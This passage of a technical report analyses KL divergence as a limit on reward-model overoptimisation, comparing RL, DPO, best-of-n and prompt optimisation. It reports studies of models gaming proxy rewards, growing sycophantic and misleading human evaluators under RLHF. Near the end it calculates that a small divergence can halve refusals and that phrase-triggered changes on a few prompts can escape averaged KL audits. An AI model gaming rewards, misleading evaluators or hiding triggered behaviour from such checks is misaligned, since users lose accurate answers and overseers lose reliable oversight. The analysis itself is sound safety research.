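This loss includes the base policy but does not directly limit divergence from it, because the loss depends only on the two responses in the pair. Training can make both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster, as Gui and colleagues point out about a related method. In their experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses.

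The same loss on a preference pair can go with very different divergences, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.01, and training reduces the preferred one to 0.001 and the rejected one to 0.00001. The loss improves, although the preferred response is now ten times rarer. If the lost probability spreads proportionally over all other responses, the divergence is 0.017 nats. If it all goes to a single response that previously had a probability of one in a billion, the divergence is 0.32 nats.

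Using the same $\beta$ for two methods therefore does not match their divergences. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, at $\beta$ values of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The task requires responses in a fixed format, which DPO failed to follow on unfamiliar inputs when $\beta$ was low. GRPO generated its own responses during training and received a penalty as soon as one broke the format. The methods differed in stability at equal $\beta$, but their KL divergences could have differed by almost any amount.

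Measured divergence gives a better comparison. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They found consistent patterns of overoptimisation across KL budgets, although these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. The result was surprising for IPO, which was supposed to prevent overoptimisation by design. Çağatan and Akgün add that such methods can overoptimise before completing one pass through the training data.

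*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used KL to compare online methods, which keep sampling new responses from the current policy, with offline methods, which learn from a fixed set. On four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat, the performance of both rose and then fell as KL increased. At the same KL, online methods generally performed better, and their peak performance was higher on every dataset.

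The online and offline curves did not coincide, so equal KL did not mean equal loss through overoptimisation. The comparison showed that one group of methods performed better at the same KL, but it could not show how much optimisation pressure each had applied.

Researchers still disagree about why offline training uses the budget less effectively. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* summarises the 2024 results and reports that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explains the gap. The paper suggests that offline methods regularise the policy badly because they train only on responses that the policy did not generate. Gui and colleagues suspect that the gap may be artificial. They trained a model offline to imitate best-of-n, using the best and worst of several samples from the base policy, and it did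 much better than models trained with DPO or IPO on the original preference data. They did not compare it with an online method, which would be the obvious test.

### Whether KL predicts forgetting

The case for KL as a common measure is strongest for effects on unrelated behaviour, one of the four things that equal pressure could mean. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much of its old ability a model loses when it learns a new task through reinforcement learning and through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of example responses.

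They trained Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. The supervised examples for mathematics came from DeepSeek R1 and those for chemistry from GPT-4o. They trained dozens of models with different learning rates and batch sizes, then tested each on its new task and on six older benchmarks in areas such as common sense, general knowledge and programming.

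Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but caused much more forgetting, especially in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop elsewhere. A further test outside language used a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, trained to pick up a can and tested on opening and closing drawers.

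Finding out what determined the forgetting took hundreds of complete training runs, too many to do with a language model, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small network that classified images of handwritten digits and clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised the clothing. The digit task was to tell odd from even, and any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 for a picture of a 4.

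This leaves many solutions with 100% accuracy at different distances from the base. Suppose the base network spreads its answers for even digits evenly over the five correct labels. A supervised run that teaches it to answer 0 for every even digit moves it $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats. A run that teaches it to answer 0 or 4 with equal probability moves it 0.92 nats, and a run that keeps all five labels equally likely need not move it at all.

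In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned rather than on the training algorithm. When they plotted forgetting against KL, runs from reinforcement learning and from supervised training on different labellings fell on a single curve. A quadratic in KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, compared with 80% for total variation and 34% to 58% for measures of weight change. As a causal test, they calculated the correct labelling with the smallest divergence from the base model and used it for supervised training, which caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

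On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues also separated two features of reinforcement learning, the use of the model's own samples and the penalty for wrong answers. A version that trained only on the model's own correct answers moved about as little as GRPO, while an offline method that penalised wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. So learning from its own samples kept the model close to the base. One theoretical reason is that, for a pass/fail reward, the always-passing policy closest to the base is the base policy restricted to its passing answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that idealised reinforcement learning converges to the closest always-passing policy the model can represent, though the proof needs a condition that neural networks do not generally satisfy.

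In 2022, Gao and colleagues objected that KL counts changes that have no effect on the reward. In these results, always answering 0 is such a change, and it coincided with the loss of an unrelated ability. A measure that ignored this change would have tracked proxy gain better but forgetting worse.

The evidence is weaker for language models, where the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variance. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and mention that the residuals average zero. This is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so it is not evidence for or against their explanation. They also don't know why a larger divergence on one task damages performance on another. They did not test frontier models or reinforcement learning that reuses old samples, and they measured forgetting only as lower benchmark scores, which would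 not show changes of tone or new harmful behaviours.

The direction of the divergence also matters. Their best predictor was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, averaged over the base policy's responses, and the direction used in this report's definition explained slightly less, 93%. For other methods, the two directions can give very different values. For best-of-n without ties, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ is $n-1-\log n$, which at n = 16 is 12.2 nats, compared with 1.84 in the usual direction. It is so much larger because selection makes low-ranked responses extremely rare.

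KL on the new task can predict forgetting only when a change made for that task carries over to others, as it does when training changes shared weights. If a developer uses best-of-16 only for chemistry questions, the model's answers to other questions stay the same, so KL on the chemistry questions, measured in either direction, does not predict forgetting.

### Similar KL with different results

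Even among trained models, KL can miss obvious changes in the output. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and summarisation, using DPO and IPO with several values of $\beta$. Some of these runs matched the win rates of their method for imitating best-of-n but nearly doubled the average response length. The estimated KL did not reflect this difference.

Gui and colleagues suspect that the estimates are wrong. The space of possible texts is enormous and the sample is small, and a method that penalises an estimated divergence can exploit errors in the estimate. But the true divergence could also have been small. If the base policy stops after each sentence with probability 1/5, it writes five sentences on average. Lowering this probability to 1/10 and changing nothing else doubles the average length, but the total divergence is only 0.37 nats, about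 as much as the formula gives for best-of-3. Gui and colleagues did not test which explanation was right, and a better estimator would help only if the estimates were wrong.

Çağatan and Akgün found a different mismatch, between KL and overoptimisation. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and compared the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied output and needs no reference model. They tried six bonus strengths and several learning rates in more than 40 training runs, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries.

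With the entropy bonus, the 1B and 6.9B models' divergence from the base model grew roughly linearly, without immediate collapse. The 2.8B model reached similar divergences and overoptimised severely, failing to beat its starting model at every setting tried. With a KL penalty, the 2.8B model trained stably at a learning rate at least ten times higher.

As the policy drifts, a KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus grows when the policy's own responses become less probable, which drift may cause, so it can reward further drift. In the entropy runs, the divergence between successive updates kept increasing. For the 2.8B model, even cutting PPO's limit on each update from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not prevent the collapse.

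In some runs with a weak KL penalty, the policy eventually overoptimised even though successive updates stayed within bounds. Neither the distance from the base model nor the size of the last update was enough to tell a good run from a bad one.

Çağatan and Akgün conclude that a safe KL budget depends on the model. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that their 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter policies reached their best gold reward at almost the same KL. They used the same proxy for both policies. Çağatan and Akgün started their reward models from the fine-tuned policy, so the reward models may also have changed with model size, and a worse reward model could explain an earlier collapse. Çağatan and Akgün also ran each setting only once, and they acknowledge that chance could explain why the middle-sized model did worst. Their runs show that one KL threshold need not suit every setup,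 but they don't establish that model size is the reason.

### Prompt edits and changes in behaviour

Changing a prompt creates a new policy even though the weights stay the same. An experimenter can measure how far it diverges from the old policy by generating responses with the new prompt, computing the probability of each under both prompts, and averaging the log ratios. The model with the old prompt replaces the base model as the reference, so the result depends on which prompt the developers started from.

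Automatic prompt optimisers rewrite a prompt many times and keep the versions that score best. Their budgets usually limit the number of edits, tokens or examples. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares prompt optimisation with training and with selection among samples, and argues that an edit budget limits changes to the text but not to the model's behaviour. For example, if a model answers in French once in a million times, and adding the three words "Answer in French" makes it do so almost always, its behaviour diverges from the original by at least about 13.8 nats. A page of instructions that the model already follows might cause almost no divergence.

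Wahi's is a framework paper, with no new experiments on language models, so it does not establish how many nats real prompt edits use. Its mathematics does clarify what a limit on KL would add. Suppose the error of the proxy, the proxy reward minus the gold reward, always lies within a range of width $M$. Then moving $K$ nats from the base can change the average error by at most

$$M\sqrt{K/2}.$$

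This bound applies to prompts, training and selection alike, provided someone has measured $K$; the number of edits is not a substitute. It is useful only for small divergences, because at 2 nats it reaches $M$, the largest change possible.

Within the bound, a policy that moves further from the base does not necessarily do worse. In an example from Wahi, the base policy produces three outputs with equal probability. All three have a gold reward of 0, but the proxy wrongly gives the second a reward of 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.280 nats from the base but chooses the overrated output less often than the base does. Another, with probabilities of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, is only 0.013 nats away but chooses it more often.

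A larger example has five outputs and two faulty proxies. Wahi represents the prompt by a single number that shifts probability along one fixed feature of the outputs, and caps its size at 2. He does not claim that real prompts work this way. The optimiser picks the best setting for each proxy, and the probabilities in the paper also let us calculate the divergence:

| Fault in the proxy | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
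|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates two rare, poor outputs | 0.30 → 0.79 | 0.31 → 0.60 | 1.22 |
| Overrates the commonest output, which is worthless | 0.75 → 0.87 | 0.31 → 0.04 | 0.44 |

Both policies use the whole prompt budget. The policy that moves almost three times as far nearly doubles the gold reward, because the cap stops it from producing the rare outputs often enough to do much damage. The other policy only has to produce a common output more often, which takes little divergence.

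Wahi also describes a deployed system in which a prompt revision raised the share of explanations that an automatic judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured. The system became no more precise at identifying defects, which was its real task. Without a measured KL, nobody can tell whether this was a small change in wording that the judge overvalued or a large change in behaviour that did not help.

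Limits on each prompt revision have the same weakness as limits on each training update, because many small edits can add up to a different prompt. Wahi recommends recording the prompt's total length, the added examples, the cumulative change, and the drift in behaviour on a separate set of inputs. Developers with access to the model's token probabilities could measure that drift in nats, as they would for a fine-tuned model.

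## Whether choosing among samples is safer than changing the model

In December 2022, two months after Gao and colleagues published their warning, researchers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety, debated whether best-of-n is safer than reinforcement learning. Buck Shlegeris had written in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022) that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) seemed no worse than prompting a model carefully or filtering its outputs. He used "filtering" to mean best-of-n, such as generating 100 outputs and using another model to select the best.

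If choosing among samples and changing the model can raise the proxy reward by the same amount but affect the gold reward very differently, then matching the two methods by proxy gain is not enough to compare their optimisation pressure either.

### davidad's argument

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, replied with four premises:

1. Human feedback is systematically wrong. Raters approve of impressive but made-up answers much more than of "I don't know".
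2. In internet text, the features that raters look for, such as seeming well reasoned, go together with the qualities they really want, such as consistency with known facts. A model trained to predict this text keeps some of that correlation.
3. Reinforcement learning breaks the correlation, because it favours whatever raises the rating.
4. Filtering preserves the correlation while it optimises, so the selected outputs are more likely to have the qualities that raters wanted.

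Shlegeris accepted the first two premises. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide direct evidence for the first in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher almost half the time. The second premise fits the experiments of Gao and colleagues, in which light optimisation of the proxy also raised the gold reward.

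The disagreement was about the other two premises. davidad called the failure in the third premise "causal Goodhart". Ratings and quality are correlated in the base policy, but training that acts directly on the ratings need not improve quality.

### Reweighting the base policy

Shlegeris pointed out that the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the tilted policy, which only reweights the base policy's answers. He didn't see why this kind of reinforcement learning should cause more causal Goodhart than best-of-n.

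With ideal training, neither best-of-n sampling nor reinforcement learning breaks the correlation between ratings and truth, because both leave the relative probabilities of equally rated answers unchanged. They change only how often each rating occurs, so if 70% of the base policy's answers with a certain rating are true, 70% of the answers with that rating are still true afterwards.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, express this as a pair of exact formulas. Let $b(y)$ be 1 if a response shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and 0 otherwise. In the notation used earlier, with $u$ for the response's rank, its frequency changes by

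$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(b,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}\ \text{ for the tilted policy,}\qquad n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(b,\,u^{n-1}\big)\ \text{ for best-of-}n.$$

Both covariances are taken over the base policy's responses, so either method makes a behaviour more common if it is overrepresented among highly weighted responses.

The two methods weight answers differently, though, so their results can differ. Suppose 50% of the base policy's answers correct the user and have a reward of 1, 49% agree with the user and have a reward of 0, and 1% agree and have a reward of 5. The tilted policy with $\beta=1$ raises the average reward from 0.55 to 2.63 and the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 59%. Best-of-52 reaches the same average reward but lowers the share to 41%. Later in the thread, Shlegeris made the general point that the joint distribution of ratings and real quality determines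 which method does worse at a given reward. He saw no particular reason to expect it to be reinforcement learning.

Shlegeris's reply also depends on the KL penalty, which he was uneasy about himself. davidad had thought that the KL term in RLHF was only PPO's limit on each update. When he learned that InstructGPT also penalised distance from the original model, he felt "slightly better about RLHF now, but not much". He argued that a tiny penalty would not protect the correlation and a huge one would stop the model from learning anything from the feedback. Lawrence Chan answered that filtering has the same problem, since demanding a high enough proxy score leads to the same failures. But best-of-n reweights the base policy at any n, whereas PPO does so only if training gets close to its optimum. Shlegeris's argument also does not cover the many recent recipes that have no KL penalty.

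### Strong filtering also fails

Erik Jenner doubted that the third and fourth premises could both hold if the two methods had to reach the same proxy reward. He suggested that filtering might seem safer only because nobody filters hard enough to match a fine-tuned model's ratings, which would probably take too much computation.

Filtering fails when it is strong enough. The best-of-n runs of Gao and colleagues show this, as does a smaller experiment in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024). The smaller experiment used proxy reward models based on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and a gold model based on a 2.8-billion-parameter one. As n increased, the gold reward of best-of-n rose and then fell.

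The gold reward can fall even if the mix of good and bad answers at each rating stays the same. This happens if the answers with the very highest ratings were already worse, on average, than those just below them. A correlation between rating and quality that holds over most of the base policy's answers may not hold among its top-rated ones. In the sleep example, best-of-16 recommends the useless supplement 81% of the time, although neither the supplement nor its score has changed.

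davidad replied that this kind of failure, extremal Goodhart, requires high approval to rule out high usefulness. He expected some of the most highly approved answers to be among the most useful, and others to be among the least. But the existence of good top-rated answers doesn't mean that a filter will find them. That depends on how common they are in the base policy compared with bad answers that score equally well. Jenner gave a reason for concern: raters may prefer simple answers because they feel surer about judging them, and the simplest answer that looks right may often be false.

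Jenner nevertheless came to agree that reinforcement learning was probably worse, though he didn't know by how much. He became less sure again after considering the argument about reweighting. Rohin Shah thought that filtering might have the worse extremal problem. Training can change how the model produces its answers, whereas filtering can only reach a high score by picking more and more extreme samples.

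### A model with three submodules

Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built a small model in which reinforcement learning really does worse. A language model has three submodules. A tries to be both true and persuasive, B tries to be true without affecting persuasiveness, and C tries to be persuasive without affecting truth. Their outputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent Gaussian variables with positive means, and the model mixes them with weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that add up to one:

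$$\text{truth}=\alpha a+\beta b,\qquad \text{persuasiveness}=\alpha a+\gamma c.$$

Raters can measure only persuasiveness. Marks assumes that reinforcement learning leaves the submodules alone and adjusts the weights.

For example, suppose the weights start at one third each, $a$ and $b$ have mean 1, $c$ has mean 2, and all three have a standard deviation of 1. The base policy then averages 0.67 for truth and 1 for persuasiveness. Because both scores include $a$, filtering for persuasiveness also raises truth, by half a point for every point of persuasiveness gained. Best-of-36 raises persuasiveness to 2 and truth to 1.17. Reinforcement learning puts all the weight on C, the submodule with the highest average persuasiveness, which also raises persuasiveness to 2 but reduces truth to 0.

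If we swap the means of $a$ and $c$, training puts all the weight on A instead. Persuasiveness again reaches 2, and truth also reaches 2, compared with only 1.5 under best-of-36. So in this model, whether reinforcement learning is safer than filtering depends on which submodule earns the reward most easily. Reinforcement learning can also increase persuasiveness much further. If $c$ had a mean of 10, training would reach a persuasiveness of 10, but best-of-n would need around $10^{40}$ samples to do the same.

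Paul Christiano objected that the result comes from a limit on what the model can do. Because the weights must add up to one, giving more weight to C means giving less to A and B, so training has to trade truth for persuasiveness. He argued that with a KL penalty, only a limit of this kind can produce such a mismatch. Without the penalty, the outcome depends on the details of gradient descent, and he didn't know which method would do better.

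The numbers support his objection. If each weight could rise to 1 independently, training would set $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 1, and there would be no pressure to change $\beta$. Persuasiveness would rise to 3 and truth would double to 1.33.

Marks replied that a mixture of three fixed submodules could not reproduce the tilted policy even with arbitrary weights, whatever their sum. He doubted that a real fine-tuned network would approximate it well either. He agreed that the competition between submodules was the assumption he trusted least. He also doubted that the model explains the overoptimisation seen in practice, because best-of-n also overoptimises in practice but does not in the model.

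The change that training makes here does show up in the KL divergence. Moving all the weight to C makes the divergence infinite, because truth is then 0 for every answer. If 5% of the weight stays on A, the divergence of the two scores is about 8.7 nats, compared with 2.6 for best-of-36.

### Two correlated scores

Chan mentioned that reinforcement learning finds sentences more than 30 nats from the base policy, a distance best-of-n could reach only with about $10^{13}$ samples. In reply, Jenner gave a simpler example and claimed that training might find a worse solution than filtering even if both scored equally well on the proxy.

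Suppose a proxy $X$ and the quantity we want, $Y$, are both standard normal under the base policy, with a correlation of 0.8. Best-of-1,000 raises the mean of $X$ by 3.24 standard deviations and, because of the correlation, raises the mean of $Y$ by 0.8 times as much, or 2.59. Training could instead raise the mean of $X$ by 3.24 and change nothing else, in which case $Y$ would not improve. Jenner didn't know which kind of change RLHF makes. He thought a network might have partly separate mechanisms for being right and for getting high ratings, and that training might strengthen only the second. Another commenter guessed that it would strengthen both, the second slightly more.

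The thread did not work out the KL divergence of these policies. For a correlation $c$, moving the mean of $X$ by $g$ and the mean of $Y$ by $h$ standard deviations gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{g^2}{2}+\frac{(h-cg)^2}{2(1-c^2)}.$$

The first term is the number of nats needed to raise the proxy. The second is the number of extra nats needed to move $Y$ by more or less than the correlation implies. With $g=3.24$, the first term is 5.25 nats. The second is zero if $Y$ moves by 2.59, as the correlation implies, and 9.3 nats if $Y$ doesn't move.

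| Policy | Gain in X | Gain in Y | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 5.91 |
| Shift that keeps the correlation | 3.24 | 2.59 | 5.25 |
| Shift of X alone | 3.24 | 0 | 14.6 |
| Shift that keeps the correlation, plus a change of 4.3 in an unrelated feature | 3.24 | 2.59 | 14.6 |
| Shift that improves Y by twice as much as the correlation implies | 3.24 | 5.19 | 14.6 |

Shifting $X$ alone breaks the correlation and nearly triples the divergence. A KL penalty would therefore steer training away from that shift, as Shlegeris argued, if the model can represent the lower-divergence shift. But three of the policies in the table have the same proxy gain and the same divergence of 14.6 nats, while $Y$ rises by 0, 2.59 and 5.19. The total divergence shows that a policy diverged more than the proxy gain required, but not whether the excess damaged $Y$, improved it or changed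 something else.

A KL limit also protects a weak correlation less well than a strong one. Raising $X$ alone by the same amount takes 54 nats at a correlation of 0.95 but only 7.0 nats at 0.5, so a budget of 10 nats would rule it out at 0.95 and allow it at 0.5. A weak correlation leaves less to lose, though, since best-of-1,000 gains only 1.62 in $Y$ at a correlation of 0.5.

These shifts have the smallest divergence of any policy with the same average gains, so the formula also limits how much any policy can change the average of $Y$. The earlier rough estimate for PPO was a divergence of 30 nats for a proxy gain of about 2.3 standard deviations. With those figures and a correlation of 0.8, the average of $Y$ could have changed by anywhere from −2.6 to +6.3.

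### Evidence from trained models

To decide between the two sides, an experimenter would train a policy and run best-of-n from the same base model with the same reward model, then use an independent measure of quality to compare their answers at equal proxy scores on each prompt. The answers should be equally good on average if training only reweights the base policy, but the trained policy's answers should be worse if training breaks the correlation between proxy score and quality. Ideally, the experimenter would train one policy with a KL penalty and one without.

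Shlegeris cited Gao and colleagues' finding that the gold reward followed the proxy reward similarly under best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning reached the higher peak gold reward, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training generally tends to break the correlation between the two rewards. Chan added that the trained policies had a much higher KL divergence at the same proxy reward, so most of the extra divergence probably affected neither reward.

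davidad did not think that this experiment addressed his concern. He distinguished the learned reward, the judgement of a human who clicks a thumbs-up, and the judgement that a whole research group would reach with unlimited time. In his view the gold model stood for the second, while he was worried about the gap between the second and the third.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between human approval and correctness in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 to judge each program, and compared these judgements with reliable labels. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely improved, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. For answers, approval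 rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points, depending on the reward model, again with little gain in correctness.

These results show that training against human approval can go wrong in the way davidad feared, but they don't show that filtering would have avoided the problem. Any method that selects for approval will favour the more convincing wrong answers, so evaluators should make more mistakes under best-of-n too.

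The programming task allows a sharper check. The training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest unit tests and 0 otherwise. A fully correct program passes both, so any reweighting that raises the pass rate on a problem must raise the share of correct programs in the same proportion. Suppose 50% of the initial model's programs pass and 15% are correct. Raising the pass rate to 64% by reweighting would raise the correct share to about 19%. If the pass rate rose without this improvement, PPO must have learned to pass the simple tests in new ways. But Wen and colleagues evaluated 250 problems, and a difference of four points is close to what chance could produce in a sample that size. A best-of-n run from the initial model would have helped.

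Sharma and colleagues come closer to comparing the methods directly. They used the Claude 2 reward model for both and tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one test, the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but attributed it to the wrong poet. The model repeated the mistake less often as n rose to 32, but more often as reinforcement learning went on. These opposite trends fit davidad's argument. However, best-of-n started from a version of Claude 1.3, while the reinforcement learning was part of Claude 2's own training, with its own mix of prompts, so the two shared only the reward model. Opposite trends also don't prove that training broke a correlation, since ideal reweighting can produce them too when a few agreeing answers have very high rewards.

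Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, measured whether a model praises a poem more when the user says they like it. With the reward model UltraRM, best-of-n increased this bias as n rose to 32, so choosing among samples is not always safe. When they subtracted a penalty for sycophancy from the same reward, best-of-n reduced the bias.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the base policy's answers predict the effect of optimisation. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as their theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting point across all prompts. This is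 a little surprising if correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, though a minority of prompts with large reward gaps could explain it. Splitting the PPO results by prompt in the same way would show whether training also increases sycophancy only where the base policy's agreeing answers score higher.

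## How small targeted changes fit within a small budget

Gao and colleagues also warned that a very small but well-aimed change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. The minimum budget depends mainly on how often the base policy already shows the target behaviour, and we can calculate it exactly.

### The least divergence that makes an event more likely

Let $A$ be any set of responses to a prompt, such as all those that recommend a useless supplement. Suppose the base policy returns a member of $A$ with probability $p$ and the optimised policy does so with probability $q$. The divergence then splits into three parts:

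$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\left[q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]+q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{in}}\,\|\,\pi_{0,\text{in}})+(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{out}}\,\|\,\pi_{0,\text{out}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{in}}$ is the optimised policy's distribution over the responses inside $A$, and $\pi_{\text{out}}$ is its distribution over the rest. The last two terms are never negative, and they are zero if the policy keeps the relative probabilities within each group. The bracket is therefore the smallest divergence at which the probability of $A$ can rise from $p$ to $q$.

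| Base probability | Raised to 1% | Raised to 10% | Raised to 50% | Made certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.08 nats | 1.06 nats | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 nats | 0.37 nats | 2.8 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in 100 | – | 0.14 nats | 1.6 nats | 4.6 nats |

A policy can make a one-in-a-million response 10,000 times as likely with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, less than half of what the no-ties formula gives for best-of-2. The log density ratio for that response is 9.2, but the policy gives the response only 1% of the time. If the policy always gave it, the KL divergence would be 13.8 nats, because every sampled response would have a large density ratio.

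The table also covers removing a behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, making it refuse only half the time raises the probability of not refusing from 1% to 50%, which takes 1.6 nats.

For a rare event whose probability rises by a factor of $n$, so that $q=np$, the bracket is approximately

$$q\left(\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}\right).$$

The factor in parentheses is the formula for best-of-n when there are no ties. Best-of-n uses that whole amount because it favours every high-ranked response, while a policy that targets one event uses only a fraction $q$ of it.

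### What a budget guarantees

A limit on KL still gives some protection. In the bracket, the terms $q\log q+(1-q)\log(1-q)$ are never below $-\log 2$, and the term with $\log(1-p)$ only adds to the divergence. A policy with a divergence of at most $K$ therefore satisfies

$$q\le\frac{K+\log 2}{\log(1/p)}.$$

A budget of half a nat cannot raise the probability of an event from one in a million to above about 9%. Solving the exact equation numerically lowers this limit to 5.1%.

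The limit on an event's probability falls slowly as the event becomes rarer. For an event with a base probability of one in a trillion, the exact limit at half a nat is 2.2%, slightly less than half the limit for a one-in-a-million event. Holding a one-in-a-million event to ten in a million would require a budget of about 0.000014 nats. Best-of-10 guarantees the same limit at up to 1.40 nats, because it can't make any response more than ten times as likely.

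Approximations for small budgets can badly understate the danger from rare events. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) treat a language model as a combination of sub-agents and study how much a small update can change the probability of a misaligned outcome. To first order, the change equals the covariance, under the base policy, between the event and the log density ratio. For a small divergence $K$, this implies a maximum change of about $\sqrt{2Kp(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the event's base probability. When $p$ is 50%, 0.005 nats can move it by 5 percentage points, which agrees with the exact calculation. For a one-in-a-million event and 0.08 nats, the approximation gives 0.04%, but the true maximum is 1%. Reaching 1% multiplies the event's probability by 10,000, a log ratio of 9.2, which is too large for the approximation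 to hold even though the average divergence is small.

### One overrated sentence among a million

Lawrence Chan gave an example of such an event in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's post. In his example, a million ordinary sentences have proxy rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence has a proxy reward of 100,000. The base policy is equally likely to produce any of them, so it produces the adversarial sentence about once in a million draws.

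| Policy | KL (nats) | Chance of the adversarial sentence | Mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 0.0001% | 50 |
| Adversarial sentence raised to 1%, the rest unchanged | 0.08 | 1% | 1,050 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 0.01% | 109 |
| Only sentences with a reward above 99 | 4.6 | 0.01% | 110 |
| Best-of-10,000 | 8.2 | 1% | 1,094 |

The targeted policy raises the mean proxy reward by about 1,000 with a divergence of 0.08 nats. Best-of-n needs about 10,000 samples to return the adversarial sentence as often, which gives a divergence of 8.2 nats by the formula. The two policies have almost the same proxy gain, but their divergences differ by a factor of about a hundred.

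Best-of-100 is much safer than the targeted policy, although its divergence is over forty times as high. It almost always returns an ordinary sentence with a reward of about 99, and returns the adversarial sentence only once in 10,000 draws. Chan's example of filtering, which keeps only sentences with a reward above 99, fails at the same rate.

Chan argued that it would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to set a KL penalty that improved the reward without making the policy repeat the adversarial sentence. Calculating the tilted policy confirms this for his numbers. Lowering the penalty strength $\beta$ from about 10,800 to 5,400 raises the probability of the adversarial sentence from 1% to 99%. At either strength, the best ordinary sentence is less than 2% more likely than the worst. Raising the average reward of the ordinary sentences from 50 to 60 would require lowering $\beta$ to about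 80, at which point the policy would almost always return the adversarial sentence.

A hard limit on KL works no better. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the limit can be no higher than about 0.0004 nats, which would let the average reward of ordinary sentences rise by less than one point.

Chan limited his argument to proxies with huge upward errors that developers have not clipped. With every score clipped at 100, a tilted policy with $\beta=80$ raises the average reward to 60 and returns the adversarial sentence less than twice in a million draws. In this case, clipping the reward protects the policy far better than limiting its divergence.

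The example shows what an ideal optimiser would do, but real training might never find the adversarial sentence. Reinforcement learning can reward a sentence directly only after sampling it, and half a million samples have about a 39% chance of including a one-in-a-million sentence. The chance is higher if training on similar sentences first makes this one more likely.

### Changes that averages hide

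Suppose training moves the policy by 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand and leaves it unchanged on the rest. This adds only 0.01 nats to the mean divergence across prompts, but on the affected prompts, 10 nats is enough for the policy to always give a response that the base policy gave once in 22,000 draws. A model that behaves normally unless a prompt contains a particular phrase could fit this pattern.

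An experimenter who estimates the divergence from 256 random prompts has a 77% chance of drawing none of the affected ones, in which case the estimate would be zero. Sampling more responses to the same 256 prompts would not help.

A limit on the average divergence still limits how often the event occurs across all prompts. If the base probability is one in a million on every prompt, an average of half a nat keeps the overall rate at or below 5.1%. But the policy could use that budget to produce the bad output every time on 3.6% of prompts and otherwise behave like the base policy.

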